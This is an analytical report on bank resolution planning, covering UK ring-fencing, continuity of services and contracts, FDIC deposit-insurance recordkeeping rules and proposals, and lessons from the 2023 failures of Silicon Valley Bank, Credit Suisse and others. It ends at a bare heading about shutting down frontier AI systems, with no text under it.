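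The Skeoch review found that ring-fencing had contributed to making retail banks in large, complex groups easier to supervise and giving them ample capital and cash. It gave less support to the original idea that an authority could save the retail bank and let the rest of the group go into insolvency. Companies outside the ring-fence also provide critical functions, including corporate banking and lending between financial institutions, and the Bank of England told the review that their insolvency would probably not be a credible option. Separation can also weaken these companies, which are more exposed to sudden withdrawals and have fewer good assets to borrow against.

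The review also did not credit ring-fencing with reducing the expectation of bailouts. The Bank of England had estimated that this expectation was worth about £45 billion to shareholders of UK banks in 2010 and less than £5 billion by the end of 2016, and it attributed the fall mainly to the new resolution regime. Ring-fencing did not take effect until 2019, although Parliament had passed the law in 2013 and investors may have anticipated it.

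The Conservative opposition now wants to abolish ring-fencing. Hansard's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) records its spokesman in the Lords asking what ring-fencing achieves for stability that resolution and other rules do not. The best answer is that it keeps money in the retail bank before anyone knows how a resolution will go. This has some value because no major British bank has yet been through a bail-in under the current resolution regime, but it does not justify every detail of the fence. For example, a rule about where junior lawyers may work protects depositors much less than one about where their bank's cash is held.

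The Skeoch review recommended keeping the regime for now and eventually letting the authorities release banks that they judge resolvable. Releasing those banks is sensible in principle, since separation is only a means to an orderly failure. But the authorities would then rely much more on the resolvability assessment, and a mistaken judgement would be hard to reverse once a bank had merged the two sides again.

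### Extending the method to clearing houses

Britain has extended structural orders to clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee that each will be paid. The Bank of England can order a clearing house to change its legal structure so that its critical services can be separated from its other work (Bank of England, 2024). It can also order a UK parent company to set up a separate holding company above the clearing house.

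The second power is meant for cases where, for example, one company owns a clearing house, a stock exchange and a data business. If the authority had to take over that company to rescue the clearing house, it would disrupt the other two businesses as well. If a holding company owned only the clearing house, the authority could take over that holding company instead. The law allows the order for two purposes: to make the resolution powers easier to use, and to protect the rest of the group when the authority uses them.

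The procedure for clearing houses is much the same as for banks, except that the Bank of England has no duty to issue a direction when a clearing house's own remedy is inadequate. Lawmakers evidently thought the method could work for a firm whose losses come mainly from defaulting trading members rather than bad loans. But a clearing house is also a closely supervised financial firm, so this extends the method only slightly beyond banking.

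## Requirements on services, contracts and data

A bank can have plenty of capital after a bail-in and still be unable to operate the next business day. Its payments depend on suppliers who may leave, and its protection against market movements depends on trading partners who may have the right to cancel their contracts. If its records are unusable, the authority can't estimate the losses and a buyer can't tell what it is buying.

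### Mapping a critical function

To prepare, a bank maps the staff, computer systems and suppliers behind each critical function, and records which company employs or pays them. Wells Fargo failed regulators' review of its resolution plan twice, partly because it had not done this properly for the regional units it planned to sell. This map is more useful if it also shows what could interrupt each service and how soon customers would notice. The table maps card payments at an invented retail bank whose customers spend £300 million a day on debit cards.

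| What card payments need | Who provides it | What could go wrong in resolution | When customers would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each purchase | An outside processing company | It gives thirty days' notice because the bank has new owners | After a month |
| Up-to-date account balances | A sister company that runs the computers | Other companies in the group stop paying it, so it can't pay its staff | At the end of the month |
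| Fraud checks | Forty specialists at the group's investment bank | They resign, or a buyer of the investment bank keeps them | Within weeks |
| Daily settlement with the card network | A larger bank, which pays the network at 9 a.m. and collects the money at 3 p.m. | It wants the money before it pays | Monday morning |
| New cards | A printing firm | It stops deliveries | After three months, when stocks run out |

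Settlement would fail first, even though the processing company has an explicit contractual right to leave. Purchases from Friday, Saturday and Sunday all fall due on Monday, so the retail bank owes £900 million that day. If the larger bank insists on having the money in advance, the retail bank must find it six hours earlier than usual. If it can't, the card network may suspend its cards, even though the bank has enough capital and would have had the cash by the afternoon.

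A map like this goes out of date whenever the bank changes a supplier or buys another business. Smith expects merging banks to consider how combining their operations will affect their resolvability. She also reports that the Bank of England found weaknesses in continuity when it first assessed mid-tier banks, and that it tested their continuity last year. Continuity is especially important for these banks because the authority is more likely to transfer them to a buyer, who needs the services to keep running while the two businesses combine.

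### Access to payments and clearing

The larger bank in the example is an intermediary, which gives other banks access to payment systems they have not joined directly. Smith argues that intermediaries should plan to keep serving clients that are in resolution as long as the clients meet their obligations. Intermediaries should also give clients the information they need for their own planning.

An intermediary can follow this advice and still ask for its money earlier. When it pays the card network at 9 a.m. and collects from its client at 3 p.m., it lends to the client for six hours. It would reasonably hesitate to lend £900 million unsecured to a bank that failed on Friday. It may also demand collateral, cap the value of payments or ask for frequent reports on the client's cash. Clearing houses can also ask for more collateral against a member's trades.

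The bank therefore has to find out in advance what each provider is likely to demand, and include those demands in its cash forecasts. In their 2019 guidance, American regulators ask the largest groups for a playbook for each important payment system, clearing house and intermediary. The bank in the example could keep £900 million available for its first Monday in resolution. It could also arrange a second intermediary, but both might ask for cash in advance on the same day. Joining the payment system directly would remove the intermediary's demands, though it takes time and the bank would still have to meet the system's own rules.

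### Suppliers and staff who stay

The sister company that runs the computers is also a problem, because it depends on the rest of the group for income. Suppose it charges the other companies £40 million a month to cover wages, electricity and software licences. If they stop paying for two months, it needs £80 million of its own to cover those costs. That money should not be on loan to the parent, which may be unable to repay it quickly.

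A service company with enough cash and its own managers can keep serving the retail bank while the authority sells the investment bank, and can serve the buyer until the business has moved to the buyer's systems. But the cash reserve earns little, and moving thousands of employees, their pensions and their software licences into a new company takes years. Banks can instead keep shared services inside an operating bank or buy them from outsiders, if the contracts are good enough.

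A contract that can survive resolution obliges the supplier to keep providing the service at the agreed price as long as somebody pays. It also lets a part of the group that has been sold keep using the service for a fixed period. British law already prevents a supplier from terminating merely because the Bank of England has used its resolution powers, provided that the bank still meets its main obligations. But a foreign court may not apply that law, and the supplier may have another reason to terminate, such as a fall in the bank's credit rating before it failed. The law also doesn't give the buyer of part of the group the right to use a service that only the seller has ordered.

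The retail bank in the example would therefore ask the processing company to give up its right to end the contract after a change of ownership. The best time to ask is when the contract is due for renewal and the supplier wants to keep the business. A large technology company with few competitors may refuse or charge more, and a regulator's instruction to the bank does not bind the supplier. Keeping the fraud specialists is harder because the bank can't oblige people to stay, but it can offer retention bonuses, train substitutes or employ some of the specialists itself.

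### Stays on terminating financial contracts

Derivatives need separate treatment because counterparties can terminate them within hours. Suppose a bank funds £10 billion of fixed-rate mortgages with deposits whose interest rates move with the market, and uses derivatives to protect itself against a rise in rates. If its counterparties terminate and rates rise by one percentage point before the bank can replace the contracts, it will pay depositors £100 million a year more and earn nothing extra from the mortgages. Terminations can also harm other firms, because counterparties may simultaneously sell the collateral they hold and push down its price.

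A stay temporarily suspends the right to terminate. In the UK, the Bank of England can suspend it until midnight at the end of the next business day. In the US, counterparties of a bank that the FDIC has taken over must wait until 5 p.m. on the next business day. The authority uses the time to recapitalise the bank or transfer the contracts to a buyer or bridge bank. After that, counterparties can't use the resolution itself as grounds to terminate. They can still terminate if the bank or its successor misses a payment, so a stay helps only a bank with enough cash and working payment systems.

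Many of these contracts are governed by foreign law, which can make a stay hard to enforce. If a London bank has a derivative under New York law, its counterparty could ask a New York court to allow termination on Monday morning, and the court might not consider itself bound by a Bank of England order. If the counterparty has agreed in the contract to respect the British stay, the court can enforce the contract.

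In 2014, eighteen large banks agreed to change their contracts with each other in this way through a protocol from ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body. Investment funds had less reason to join, since they would be giving up a valuable right and had duties to their own clients. Regulators therefore put the obligation on the banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, for example, bars British banks from making new contracts of this kind under foreign law unless the counterparty accepts the stay. A fund that refuses has to find another bank, but most large banks face similar rules.

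The usual plan for a US parent company is bankruptcy, which does not freeze derivatives. A healthy subsidiary's counterparties might have contracts that let them terminate if the parent goes bankrupt. If many did so, the subsidiary could fail too, and single point of entry would not work. Rules that US regulators adopted in 2017 require the largest groups' contracts to limit this right and to recognise the FDIC's stays.

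### Valuation and buyers' access to data

The valuation behind a write-down can only be as precise as the bank's records. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of business loans. If its records link each loan to its collateral and payment history, a valuer might estimate the losses at £1 billion to £1.4 billion. If the records are poor, the range might be £0.5 billion to £2.5 billion. If the authority then relied on the lowest estimate, it might leave the bank short of capital, and if it relied on the highest, it might take too much from the bondholders. Smith warns that poor data and manual processes slow such decisions. A sudden run on a bank may also leave only days for a first estimate, much less time than the Bank of England's current tests allow.

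The authority also needs data to plan for the period after the first weekend. In a restructuring policy it has since replaced, the Bank of England expected a bank in a bail-in to produce a reorganisation plan within one month and to be ready to leave resolution within three to six months. To judge each restructuring option, officials would need to know how it would affect capital, how much cash it would require and which services it would disrupt. The bank can't produce that analysis in a month if its finance and technology departments use different names for the same business.

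A potential buyer needs much of the same information. Banks provide it in a virtual data room, a secure website where bidders can examine loans, deposits, contracts and staff costs. In June, *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that the FDIC's Hill wanted to replace long plans with rapid access to this kind of data, partly because of the bank failures of 2023. The FDIC's proposal that month would cut the information banks must submit by more than half, according to Seay (2026). Banks would still have to provide a map of their computer systems and details of their derivatives and similar contracts. But Cleary Gottlieb notes that they would no longer have to submit the valuation analysis that helps the FDIC find the cheapest way to resolve them.

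The FDIC has also proposed to stop requiring banks to demonstrate their capabilities and to let them choose to take a data room test instead, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026). Orrick's *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions* (2026) reports that a bank that passed the test and gave the FDIC access to its data would pay lower deposit insurance fees.

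The discount gives banks a reason to build a working data room, which is useful and is better evidence than a written description of one. However, the banks with the worst records have the most work to do to pass, so they may decide the discount isn't worth it. The FDIC would at least know which banks had not taken the test and could look at them more closely. KPMG (2026) adds that all covered banks would file every three years, without updates in between. A map of a bank's computer systems could therefore be almost three years old when the FDIC uses it.

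### Part 370, a requirement from adoption to proposed repeal

For a decade, the FDIC has required large banks to prepare to calculate how much of each depositor's money is insured. The limit is $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each category of ownership. Suppose a customer has $180,000 in a current account and $120,000 in savings, and shares a joint account of $400,000 with a spouse. The two sole accounts come to $300,000, of which $250,000 is insured. The customer's $200,000 share of the joint account belongs to a separate category and is fully insured.

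To calculate a depositor's insurance coverage correctly, the FDIC has to know whether the same person owns two sole accounts, even if one came from a bank that the failed bank bought years earlier. According to the FDIC's *Recordkeeping for Timely Deposit Insurance Determination* (2016), a joint account may not qualify for joint coverage if a signature is missing, and many records of trust accounts exist only on paper or as scanned images. The FDIC aims to give depositors their insured money by the next business day. It also has to separate insured from uninsured deposits before it can work out which form of resolution would cost its insurance fund least.

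Section 360.9, a 2008 rule, already required many banks to be able to send the FDIC their deposit data in a standard format and to place temporary holds on accounts. It covered 155 banks in 2016. FDIC staff often found missing or inaccurate data when they visited these banks, and they worried about how long it would take to transfer and process tens of millions of records. Washington Mutual had 42 million deposit accounts and Wachovia had 29 million when both deteriorated rapidly in 2008. After 2009, the FDIC had thirty days or less to prepare for 47 failures, although those banks were smaller.

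The FDIC therefore adopted Part 370 in November 2016. Any bank with at least two million deposit accounts had to build a system that could calculate the insured amount in each account within 24 hours of failure. The bank had three years to build the system and then had to certify each year that it had tested it. The FDIC would run its own tests on a three-year cycle. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2016) records that the rule applied to 38 banks, which together held more than 400 million accounts, at an estimated cost of $478 million, or about $12.6 million per bank and a little over a dollar per account.

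Banks objected that they were unlikely to fail, that the FDIC would probably arrange for all depositors to get their money anyway, and that the FDIC should upgrade its own systems instead. In *Final Rule*, a memo to the FDIC's board, senior FDIC officials Edwards and Yi (2016) replied that the financial crisis had shown how quickly large banks could fail, and that a buyer willing to take on all the deposits might be hard to find. They rejected doing the calculation at the FDIC because the bank would still have to send it "massive amounts of deposit data", which could delay payment.

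The officials made concessions on some of the records. Lawyers, trustees and brokers often hold deposits for clients whose names the bank doesn't know, and some have a duty to keep those names confidential. The final rule let banks mark many such accounts as "pending" until the account holder supplied the details after a failure, so the 24-hour deadline didn't guarantee every depositor an immediate answer. For some accounts used for everyday payments, such as certain prepaid cards, banks had to certify that the missing information would arrive in time. The FDIC (2019) later eased the rule further, after banks and their suppliers called parts of it unclear or unduly burdensome.

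### The case for taking the work back

In late October 2026, the FDIC's board voted unanimously to propose rescinding Part 370. The rule then covered 31 banks with $11.8 trillion of domestic deposits, according to the investment newsletter article *The FDIC Is Taking Back a Job It Handed 31 Big Banks* (Gayed, 2026). The proposal would move 29 of them to an amended version of section 360.9, under which the banks supply the data and the FDIC does the calculation. These banks would have eighteen months to switch and would have to keep some of Part 370's records.

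| FDIC estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Savings to the industry each year | $33 million |
| One-off cost of the change | $14 million |
| Savings over ten years | About $310 million |
| Annual savings for each of the five most complex banks | $2.1 million |
| Cost of building a system for a bank that newly reaches two million accounts | $3.5 million |

The FDIC argues that its own systems have improved enough to make the banks' systems unnecessary. It also cites the burden on growing banks, nine of which joined the regime between 2021 and 2025, and expects about one more to join each year. Gayed calls the rule a toll on growth, which is fair, but $3.5 million is only $1.75 per account for a bank with two million accounts. The annual savings come to about $2.80 per million dollars of deposits, though they may be larger because the FDIC thinks its figures "substantially understate" the real costs.

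A better argument for repeal is that one good system is easier to maintain than 31. When the insurance rules change, the FDIC would have to update its own software once, instead of checking that every bank had updated its software correctly. But the FDIC's single system would have to handle several large banks failing in the same weekend, and a fault in it would affect them all.

The proposal also revives the option that FDIC staff rejected in 2016. Computers and networks have improved since then, so the FDIC may well be right that it can now handle the data. But faster systems won't supply a missing signature or match two versions of a customer's name. Banks that run the calculation themselves can find such errors every year, whereas under the proposal the FDIC would have to find them by testing the data it receives. The records that banks must keep may therefore matter more than who runs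 the calculation.

Comments are due by 4 January 2027, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), and Part 370 stays in force until the FDIC adopts a final rule. In the meantime, the FDIC could ask one of the largest banks for its complete deposit data on a Friday evening and see whether it could finish the calculation by Saturday evening. Doing this before the banks dismantle their Part 370 systems would be sensible, because the rule gave them three years to build those systems.

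## What the 2023 bank failures showed about these preparations

Five banks failed or needed a rescue between 10 March and 1 May 2023. Some were much better prepared than others.

| Bank | Assets | Plan before the crisis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank, US | $209 billion | First plan filed in December 2022 | Closed on 10 March; most of it sold two weeks later |
| Signature Bank, US | $110 billion | None; first plan due in June 2023 | Closed on 12 March; much of it sold a week later |
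| Silicon Valley Bank UK | £11.6 billion | Ordinary insolvency | Sold to HSBC on 13 March |
| Credit Suisse, Switzerland | CHF 531 billion | Bail-in through the parent company | Takeover by UBS agreed on 19 March |
| First Republic Bank, US | About $230 billion | Third plan filed in December 2022 | Closed and sold to JPMorgan Chase on 1 May |

The Financial Stability Board, in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), called these failures the first real test of the international standard on a larger scale.

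### Credit Suisse's good marks

The Swiss regulator, FINMA, assessed Credit Suisse's preparations every year. Its *Resolution report 2023* (2023) found that at the end of 2022 the bank met its requirements for valuation and restructuring and had nearly finished its work on keeping services running. FINMA also judged the bank's Swiss emergency plan ready to implement. That plan was meant to keep Swiss deposits and payments going if the rest of the group went bankrupt. FINMA published these findings five weeks after the rescue, and Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) described them as "full marks". This applied only to resolution, and FINMA was less satisfied with the bank's plans for saving itself and had sent it several written reminders to review them.

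FINMA had few ways to force improvements. The Swiss finance ministry appointed the Expert Group on Banking Stability after the rescue, and the group's report, *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), notes that FINMA could not order a bank to change its organisation to make the global group easier to resolve, although the international standard calls for such a power. Until the end of 2022, FINMA instead let banks that made progress on resolvability hold less loss-absorbing debt. Credit Suisse had earned the maximum reduction, about 3.6% of risk-weighted assets, or roughly CHF 9 billion. This was an odd reward because it reduced the money available for a bail-in, but it probably did little harm in this case, since the bank's loss-absorbing resources were 39.5% of risk-weighted assets, against a minimum of 28.6%.

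Credit Suisse lost its customers' confidence after years of scandals and losses. In early October 2022, amid rumours on social media, customers withdrew up to CHF 15 billion a day. The bank's cash and easily sold assets fell from CHF 227 billion to CHF 120 billion in three months. A second run began on 15 March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank had failed and a large shareholder had publicly ruled out investing more in Credit Suisse. By Sunday 19 March, FINMA considered the bank no longer viable because it was running out of cash, even though its capital still met the requirements.

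A good resolvability grade therefore did not mean that the bank was unlikely to fail, or that the authorities would use the plan if it did. This is also a reason to be cautious in interpreting the clean findings the largest US banks received in 2026.

### The resolution FINMA had ready

FINMA began intensive crisis planning for Credit Suisse with foreign authorities in the summer of 2022. It valued the bank in November and March, and cut the time it needed to launch a resolution from 7–10 days to 5. On Saturday 18 March, it sent the other authorities near-final legal documents.

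Under this plan, Credit Suisse would have opened on Monday with about CHF 110 billion of equity, or about 44% of its CHF 251 billion in risk-weighted assets. It already had about CHF 37 billion. Cancelling its Additional Tier 1 bonds would have added CHF 16 billion, and converting its bail-in bonds another CHF 57 billion.

| | Takeover by UBS | Prepared resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion | Would have lost everything |
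| Additional Tier 1 investors | Lost everything | Would have lost everything |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | Kept their bonds | Would have received shares in the bank |
| Government guarantee against losses on assets | Up to CHF 9 billion, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion | None planned |
| Central bank lending with a government guarantee | Up to CHF 100 billion | Up to CHF 100 billion |
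| Future of the bank | Part of UBS | Independent, with new managers |

In the takeover, shareholders received something while the more senior Additional Tier 1 investors received nothing, reversing the usual order of losses. The government also used an emergency decree to stop both banks' shareholders from voting on the merger. UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August 2023. Although the government earned CHF 200 million from its guarantees, it had taken on a risk that the prepared resolution would have left with investors.

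### Why the Swiss authorities preferred UBS

The authorities also considered nationalising Credit Suisse but rejected this early. They gave two main reasons for choosing the takeover over resolution. Thomas Jordan, then chairman of the Swiss National Bank, argued that starting a resolution in such unstable markets could have triggered a global financial crisis. Urban Angehrn, then FINMA's chief executive, pointed out that the surviving bank would still have been Credit Suisse, with an even worse reputation. More capital might not have stopped customers from leaving.

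Whether the fear of a global crisis was justified is debatable. Most of the foreign officials and private institutions that the Expert Group on Banking Stability interviewed considered the danger much less serious than the Swiss authorities did. But they gave their views after markets had calmed, and they would not have been responsible if the bail-in had gone wrong.

Angehrn's concern is harder to answer, because a depositor can move to another bank in minutes and has little reason to wait and see whether new managers succeed. The takeover gave customers a stronger bank immediately, whereas resolution would have left them with a well-capitalised bank whose future was in doubt. In the British test's terms, resolution looked feasible, but the Swiss authorities doubted that it was credible.

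FINMA had also prepared only one method in detail, a bail-in that kept the existing bank open. It had no plan to sell Credit Suisse in a resolution because it thought the bank was too large and complex. With such a plan, it might have combined a sale to UBS with losses for some bondholders. The Expert Group also suggested that moving the business to a bridge bank could have given FINMA more time.

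FINMA could start a resolution by itself, but only the Swiss National Bank could provide the necessary cash, so the central bank effectively had a veto, which it did not use. The government had already drafted a law for guaranteed lending to a bank in resolution and was able to put the arrangement into force quickly by emergency decree.

The bail-in plan therefore went unused, but the draft lending law supported the takeover directly. The rest of the preparation gave the authorities an alternative to the takeover, and FINMA says it would have carried out the bail-in that Sunday if the banks had not reached a deal. The Financial Stability Board concludes that the international framework is sound because this alternative existed. That judgement deserves some caution, since the board wrote the standard and its members include the authorities involved. The Expert Group left open whether the plan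 would have worked.

### The doubt over American bondholders

American investors held a significant share of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds. Under US securities law, exchanging those bonds for shares counts as a sale of new securities, even if a Swiss regulator orders the exchange. The bank would have had to register the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption, and registration takes far longer than a weekend.

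The most likely exemption covers a company that exchanges its own securities with its existing investors. The same company must have issued the old bonds and the new shares, only the existing bondholders may receive the shares, and nobody may be paid to persuade them to take part. The SEC does not confirm in advance that a transaction qualifies, so Credit Suisse had to rely on a legal opinion from its American lawyers. The bank would also have had to give investors accurate information about its finances after the bail-in. SEC staff thought this would be difficult over a weekend unless the bank had already prepared its systems.

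FINMA worked on the problem with the SEC, which did not join the group of authorities planning for Credit Suisse until November 2022. By March 2023, FINMA was reasonably confident that the exchange would qualify. SEC staff nevertheless told the Financial Stability Board that a bail-in would have faced legal challenges, and nobody knows how an American court would have ruled.

Hill argues that this uncertainty could call an entire single point of entry strategy into question. The problem could affect almost any global bank that sells bail-in bonds to Americans and plans to stay open during the bail-in. Bankregblog's *Are the U.S. Securities Laws Really an Impediment to a Bank Bail-In?* reports that the FDIC's advisory committee has also discussed whether the obstacle is real. In October 2025 Hill announced that the FDIC would chair a new international task force on the subject. A bank can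 obtain legal advice and build a system to produce the necessary accounts without waiting for the task force's result.

### What Switzerland has changed since

The Expert Group recommended that FINMA be able to order organisational changes at an early stage, and that it prepare several ways of resolving a bank, including a bridge bank. Since January 2023 FINMA has been able to demand more loss-absorbing capital or more cash from a bank whose structure would obstruct a resolution. This power is closer to the American system of penalties than to the British power to order a specific change.

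Another reform, still only a proposal in November 2025, would add a resolution plan for the parent bank itself. *Deep Dive Parent Bank Resolution Planning* (2025), by the Swiss law firm Homburger, explains that the emergency plan would protect the separate Swiss subsidiary but would probably bankrupt the parent. The emergency plan therefore offered no obvious way to relieve the pressure on Credit Suisse's parent bank in March 2023.

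The government cannot easily repeat its 2023 solution, because UBS is now the only global bank based in Switzerland. A full bail-in would also be larger, since UBS had about CHF 100 billion of bail-in capital in 2023, compared with CHF 57 billion at Credit Suisse. FINMA (2025) believes it could recapitalise UBS through a bail-in, but it no longer regards the bank's Swiss emergency plan as executable. The plan largely meets the legal requirements, but UBS has to integrate it better with the global resolution plan. CeFPro Connect adds that FINMA wants UBS to make its alternative resolution options usable in practice. FINMA is applying a stricter standard than at the end of 2022, when it considered both banks' emergency plans ready.

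### Two days at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had grown quickly by taking large deposits from technology companies and their investors. Most of these deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday morning, which together came to about four-fifths of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022. The authorities closed the bank that day.

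The bank was also poorly prepared to borrow. It had not tested its access to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending in 2022 and had not arranged suitable collateral. Because the bank lacked cash in its final hours, this weakness mattered more then than anything in its resolution plan.

When the failures began, the FDIC had had the plans of Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic for only three months and was still reviewing them. Signature failed three months before its first plan was due. The two submitted plans gave officials a useful starting point, including information on where each bank operated and which parts were valuable. But the Financial Stability Board found that underdeveloped capabilities can obstruct a resolution, and it named two important ones, giving buyers information quickly and keeping essential staff.

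None of the three banks had to hold loss-absorbing debt beyond its ordinary capital. If they had issued enough long-term bonds, bondholders could have borne losses before uninsured depositors did. The FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury used an exception in the law to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, because they feared that customers would otherwise pull their money out of similar banks. The FDIC estimated in 2023 that protecting the uninsured depositors would cost $15.8 billion. It recovered the money through a special charge on other banks, with the last payment due in March 2026.

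The FDIC's own preparations worked better. Its staff had practised setting up bridge banks and knew their roles, so they could replace the directors and keep both businesses open while they looked for buyers. There had been no time to find a buyer for Silicon Valley Bank before it failed.

### The cost of bridge banks and emergency borrowing

The bridge banks kept services running, but Hill reports that both suffered large withdrawals and lost value after the failures. He does not give an amount but cites the earlier example of IndyMac, whose customers withdrew almost $3 billion in the two weeks after it failed in 2008. The FDIC sold Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and loans but was left with about $90 billion of its securities and other assets. It also kept about $60 billion of Signature's loans.

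The failures also left the FDIC with $273 billion of debt to the Federal Reserve. The two bridge banks had borrowed heavily after the failures, and First Republic had done so before it failed. The FDIC took on these debts as receiver, the official manager of a failed bank's remaining assets and debts. It paid a penalty of an extra percentage point of interest, which cost about $1 billion, and took almost nine months to repay the debt.

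The FDIC could have borrowed more cheaply against the banks' assets from the Federal Financing Bank, a government lender. But it did not complete the first such deal, for $50 billion, until September 2023, six months after the first failures. A second deal raised $43 billion in January 2024. Hill wants the FDIC to be able to borrow this way within days. Loss-absorbing debt would not have solved this problem, because a bail-in brings in no cash.

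First Republic had more time. Customers began to leave in March, but the bank survived until 1 May, when JPMorgan Chase took all its deposits and most of its assets. Its branches opened that morning under their new owner. The FDIC avoided a bridge bank but still expected to lose about $13 billion. A quick sale can therefore be expensive, although a bridge bank might have cost more.

### A different answer for Silicon Valley Bank UK

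Silicon Valley Bank UK was small and had no critical functions, so the Bank of England had planned to put it into insolvency. On Friday 10 March its customers withdrew about 30% of its deposits in five or six hours. The Bank of England announced that evening that insolvency would follow unless important new information emerged.

Officials then reconsidered. The bank's depositors and borrowers were largely the same group of British technology companies, and closing it would have cut many of them off from their money at once. The announcement also attracted potential buyers. When the bank failed to arrange a sale, the Bank of England used its resolution powers to transfer all the shares to HSBC for £1, so customers could still use the bank on Monday. It also wrote down debt that the American parent had invested in the bank.

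This was much easier because the British business had become a separate subsidiary in 2022. Before that, it was a branch, legally part of the American bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority's policy and the bank's growth plans led to this structural change. HSBC could buy the subsidiary's shares while the FDIC dealt with the American parent. If the business had still been a branch, there would have been no separate shares to sell, and the Bank of England would have depended far more on decisions in the US.

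The separation was incomplete because the subsidiary still used its parent's technology, so the Bank of England had to coordinate with the FDIC to keep those services running. The insolvency plan went unused, but it gave officials a fallback while they looked for a better option. In this case, officials' freedom to change strategy mattered more than which strategy the plan had chosen.

### The argument over what banks should prepare

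Hill and Gould conclude from the 2023 failures that the FDIC should spend less effort on banks' plans and more on its own ability to act. Hill, the FDIC's chairman, told Congress in *Oversight of Prudential Regulators* (2026) that the agency had begun testing whether large banks could supply accurate data quickly, and had removed restrictions on private investors who want to buy failed banks. The FDIC has also replaced its model for comparing bids. Staff often needed days to process bids with the old model, but can process them in hours with the new one.

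Gould (2026), in *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, went further and dismissed resolution planning as a "compliance exercise". He argued that the FDIC should not outsource its job to the banks, and wanted changes to the agency's structure and staffing to give officials less incentive to expand the exercise again. Sullivan & Cromwell notes that he and other critics have also questioned whether the FDIC had clear legal authority for the plans.

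Others think the preparations were valuable even when nobody followed them. Swissinfo reported Angehrn's argument that they had given the Swiss authorities options that did not exist ten years earlier. The Financial Stability Board suggested considering whether more banks should have to plan for failure and hold loss-absorbing debt. In the US, *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that some welcome the cuts to planning but that concerns remain.

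The 2023 failures support Hill's criticism of long narratives. On the Friday Silicon Valley Bank failed, a complete set of loan data would have been much more useful than a prediction of how the bank might fail. The failures give less support to Gould's broader argument, because the FDIC could not have produced that data unless the bank had organised its records while it was healthy. The FDIC's success in setting up bridge banks also came from planning for hypothetical failures, although it did much of that planning itself.

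### The FDIC's proposal of June 2026

The FDIC's board unanimously proposed releasing 16 of the 48 banks its planning rule now covers and cutting more than half the required content, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026). The proposal would raise the threshold for coverage from $50 billion to $100 billion and adjust it for inflation from October 2030, according to Cleary Gottlieb. Banks would no longer have to get their directors' approval for a submission or publish part of it.

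The proposal would largely restore the coverage that existed in 2023, when the threshold was $100 billion. The FDIC (2024) later required shorter filings from banks as small as $50 billion. Signature shows the risk of going back, because it had grown past $100 billion but failed before its first plan was due. Under the 2024 rule, the FDIC would have received at least basic information about such a bank while it was still growing. Under the proposal, it might again receive nothing until the bank had passed the threshold and the next filing date had arrived. Cutting speculative content is easier to justify than leaving this gap, since a short list of systems, key staff and major contracts would cost a growing bank much less than a full plan.

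A second proposal contains the deposit insurance discounts for banks that show they are ready. Sullivan & Cromwell describes two, both voluntary.

| | Data room test | Access to data |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank does | Fills a data room for buyers within 48 hours | Gives the FDIC temporary access to its main financial, deposit and loan data |
| Annual discount | 0.005% of the amount on which it pays fees | The same |
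| How often | Every three years | First round over about four years, then every seven years |
| When the discount starts | After every bank in the first group has taken the test | The first quarter after the bank signs up |

A bank that pays fees on $200 billion would save $10 million a year with each discount. It would get no discount for the data room test if it left out any required information.

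The test is still easier than a real failure. A bank would receive at least four weeks' notice of the test, whereas Silicon Valley Bank closed two days after its announcement. If the bank had started filling a data room when the heavy withdrawals began on Thursday, a 48-hour deadline would have run until Saturday. That might have been early enough for a weekend sale, but bidders would have had only about a day to study the data. An occasional test without notice would be a better check.

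Gould supports exploring the discounts but wants the FDIC to set clear standards and make the work worthwhile for banks. He also wants it to explain how it would protect the data and mentions a breach of bank data at his own agency. The law generally requires the FDIC to choose the resolution that costs its insurance fund least. Hill has also floated an exception, which Congress would have to enact, for options that cost only slightly more, according to Orrick's *FDIC's Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026).

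Comments on both proposals closed on 31 August 2026, and there was no sign of a final rule by early December. If the FDIC adopts the planning proposal, banks will have at least 270 days after the rule takes effect to make their first submissions.

### Whether investors still expect bailouts

A few failures cannot show whether the reforms changed investors' expectations of a rescue. Lenders who expect a bank to be rescued charge it less for the same risk. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, the economists Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu therefore compared the largest US banks' borrowing costs before and after Lehman's failure, adjusting for each bank's risk of insolvency.

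The economists found that borrowing had become much more expensive at the same risk of insolvency, and concluded that investors thought a bailout was much less likely than before. This fits the Bank of England's estimate that the value of expected bailouts to British banks' shareholders fell sharply between 2010 and 2016.

The result depends on a model because nobody can directly observe how likely investors think a bailout is. The method also can't fully separate the effect of the new resolution rules from the shock of Lehman's failure. Investors who had seen the government let one large bank fail might have demanded higher interest even without a new law. The study's data end before 2023, so they don't cover investors' reaction to the rescue of Credit Suisse.

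In July 2023, the Financial Stability Board asked 13 large global investors about the rescue of Credit Suisse. Their prevailing view was that the market had expected the bank to enter resolution and its bail-in bondholders to take losses. This suggests the threat of a bail-in was believable before the rescue, although the recollections of 13 investors four months later are weak evidence. But in the rescue, those bondholders kept their bonds. In the US, uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature got all their money back. Large depositors at similar banks may now expect the same protection, even if bondholders and shareholders do not.

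## What shutting down a frontier AI system would take today

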